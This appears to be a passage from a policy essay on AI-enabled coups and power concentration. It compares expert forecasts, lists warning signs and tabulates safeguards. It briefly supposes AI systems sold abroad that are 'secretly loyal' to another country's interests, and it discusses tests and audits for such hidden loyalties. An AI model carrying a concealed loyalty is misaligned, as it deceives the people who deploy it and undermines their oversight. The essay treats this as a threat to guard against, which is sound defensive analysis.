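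These answers are surprisingly consistent with each other. If each of the eight countries had an independent 12% chance of becoming authoritarian, there would be about a 25% chance that at least two would do so and about a 6% chance that at least three would. So the experts' answers imply that, if AI progress is rapid, the risk per country is similar to Davidson's estimate and covers about half as long a period. But the eight countries are not equally fragile, and their risks may be linked. For example, Davidson imagines a United States far ahead in AI selling India systems that are secretly loyal to American interests.

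A country can also become authoritarian without a coup, through elections and ordinary laws. Forecasters who gave higher estimates argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, so they too were thinking mainly about ability.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found an average estimate of 18% for catastrophic harm from "power centralization" between 2025 and 2030. The study defines this as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits, so the estimate can't be compared directly with Davidson's 10% over 30 years. Harm could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. An expert who expected large economic losses and no coups could therefore have given a high answer.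 The study describes its figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The same experts thought that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the risk from power centralization to 11%. They expected a larger reduction for competitive dynamics, the danger that a race between developers or states leads to unsafe AI, from about 17% to 7%. The two risks started at similar levels, so the experts may have seen the danger from races as easier to reduce than the danger from concentrated power. All these estimates are very uncertain, though, so the difference is only weak evidence of that. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", since the organisations that build AI are often best placed to profit from it.

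The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* lists democratic backsliding among its respondents' main worries. Respondents also feared that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Forecasters can't infer from these worries how likely either outcome is.

None of these forecasts separates ability from disposition. Forecasters could do so by asking how likely a coup attempt is and how likely an attempt is to succeed. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks some questions separately for slow and rapid AI progress, and it could ask these two the same way. If experts expected rapid progress to bring many more attempts but a lower success rate, they would probably be expecting thresholds to fall. Separate questions about presidents, officers and company heads would also help, since AI may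 affect them very differently.

### What to watch, and which safeguards help

On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson suggested some ways to tell whether the risk is growing, though he said he had no amazing answer. He would look at how far the best AI company is ahead of its competitors and openly available models, and whether companies share their strongest capabilities with political parties and other parts of government. He would also track the wealth of AI companies, how much of the government and the army AI runs, and whether anyone outside a small group can see how a company or a president uses AI to design weapons. He also listed measures that political scientists already use, such as free elections, press freedom and the extent of surveillance.

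Almost everything on this list concerns ability. Some of it is fairly easy to measure, because armies publish budgets and companies release models. But it isn't always obvious whether a trend makes a coup easier or harder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might prevent cyberattacks, but it would also leave the strongest AI in fewer hands.

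On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't meet the survey's criterion because the models had already been released, but it showed how quickly a government can restrict access to a model.

The will to stage a coup is harder to observe than the ability. The best signs are changes in what people stand to gain or lose, such as a plan to replace officers with machines or the prospect that a president will be prosecuted when he leaves office.

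Political polarisation may be a useful warning sign, because people who see their opponents as a mortal threat have more to lose by not acting. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed, Hung and colleagues, includes polarisation in a trial index of how vulnerable 27 countries are. The index combines 29 measures specific to AI with 88 measures of the health of democracy. Scores ranged from 86.2 for Denmark, the least vulnerable, to 28.6 for China. Polarisation was the weakest area for every country in the top two-thirds of the table. The index does not yet cover AI inside the executive branch, where the main danger from a president would arise, so a high score is little reassurance about a self-coup.

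The index also shows that a forecast can depend heavily on how risks are combined. New Zealand came tenth when the researchers took a simple average of its scores, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. It fell to nineteenth under a geometric mean, which penalises a single weak area more heavily. For coups, the right method depends on how the areas are related. A plotter needs both ability and disposition, so a very strong barrier to either can be enough to stop him. But a coup could come from a president, an officer or a company head, so a country that guards perfectly against two of them is still exposed to the third.

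| What to watch | What it changes | Safeguards that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A wider gap between the best private AI and what others can use | Raises $p$ for whoever controls the private AI | Wider access; outside checks on how its owners use it |
| More military force that runs without human crews | Raises $p$ for whoever commands it | Rules that require two people to approve its use; systems that refuse unlawful orders |
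| AI that does the work of officials who could object | Raises $p$ for presidents | Legal limits on its use; records open to courts and the legislature |
| Better tests for secret loyalties | Lower $p$ for company heads and make preparation riskier | Independent audits; a second supplier |
| Officers who expect machines to replace them | Lowers $S$, the value of staying put | Pensions and careers that a later government can't easily take away |
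| Leaders who expect ruin if they leave office | Lowers $S$ | Fair courts; a safe way to retire |
| A widespread belief that one winner will take everything | Raises $W$, the value of winning, and makes a rival's victory worse | Agreements that rivals can check; a refusal to build AI that would keep one ruler in power |
| Plotters who escape punishment | Raises $F$, the value of failing | Reliable prosecution |

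Safeguards that reduce ability have an advantage over those that reduce will, because a lower $p$ means fewer attempts and a smaller share that succeed. In the invented example where both changes have happened, there are 0.60 successful coups per potential plotter. Reducing $p$ by 0.2 cuts this to 0.24, raising everyone's threshold by 0.2 cuts it to 0.36, and doing both cuts it to 0.08. Safeguards on ability also work without anyone having to find out who wants power. This favours them if both kinds are equally easy to achieve, but they may not be. A government might find it cheaper to guarantee its officers' pensions than to redesign how an entire army is controlled.

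Safeguards on ability can also give power to the wrong people if governments design them badly. Davidson distinguishes limiting what AI systems may do from telling them whom to obey. A rule that blocks all help with coups, and otherwise lets people use AI as they like, gives no one new power, but making the systems loyal to the head of state would protect him from his officers while making a self-coup easier.

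Davidson similarly told AXRP that the existing checks are so weak that a single government AI project could reduce the risk of a coup, if its designers took great care to prevent one. He would still prefer several regulated projects, because they could also check one another.

The timing of safeguards may matter as much as their design. Voters usually rely on elections to remove a leader who is gathering too much power, but a danger that emerges and plays out within four years could fall entirely between two elections. Politicians would still have some reason to behave well because they care about the next vote. But a government that waited for most of these signs to worsen before acting might already be led by the person it needed to stop.
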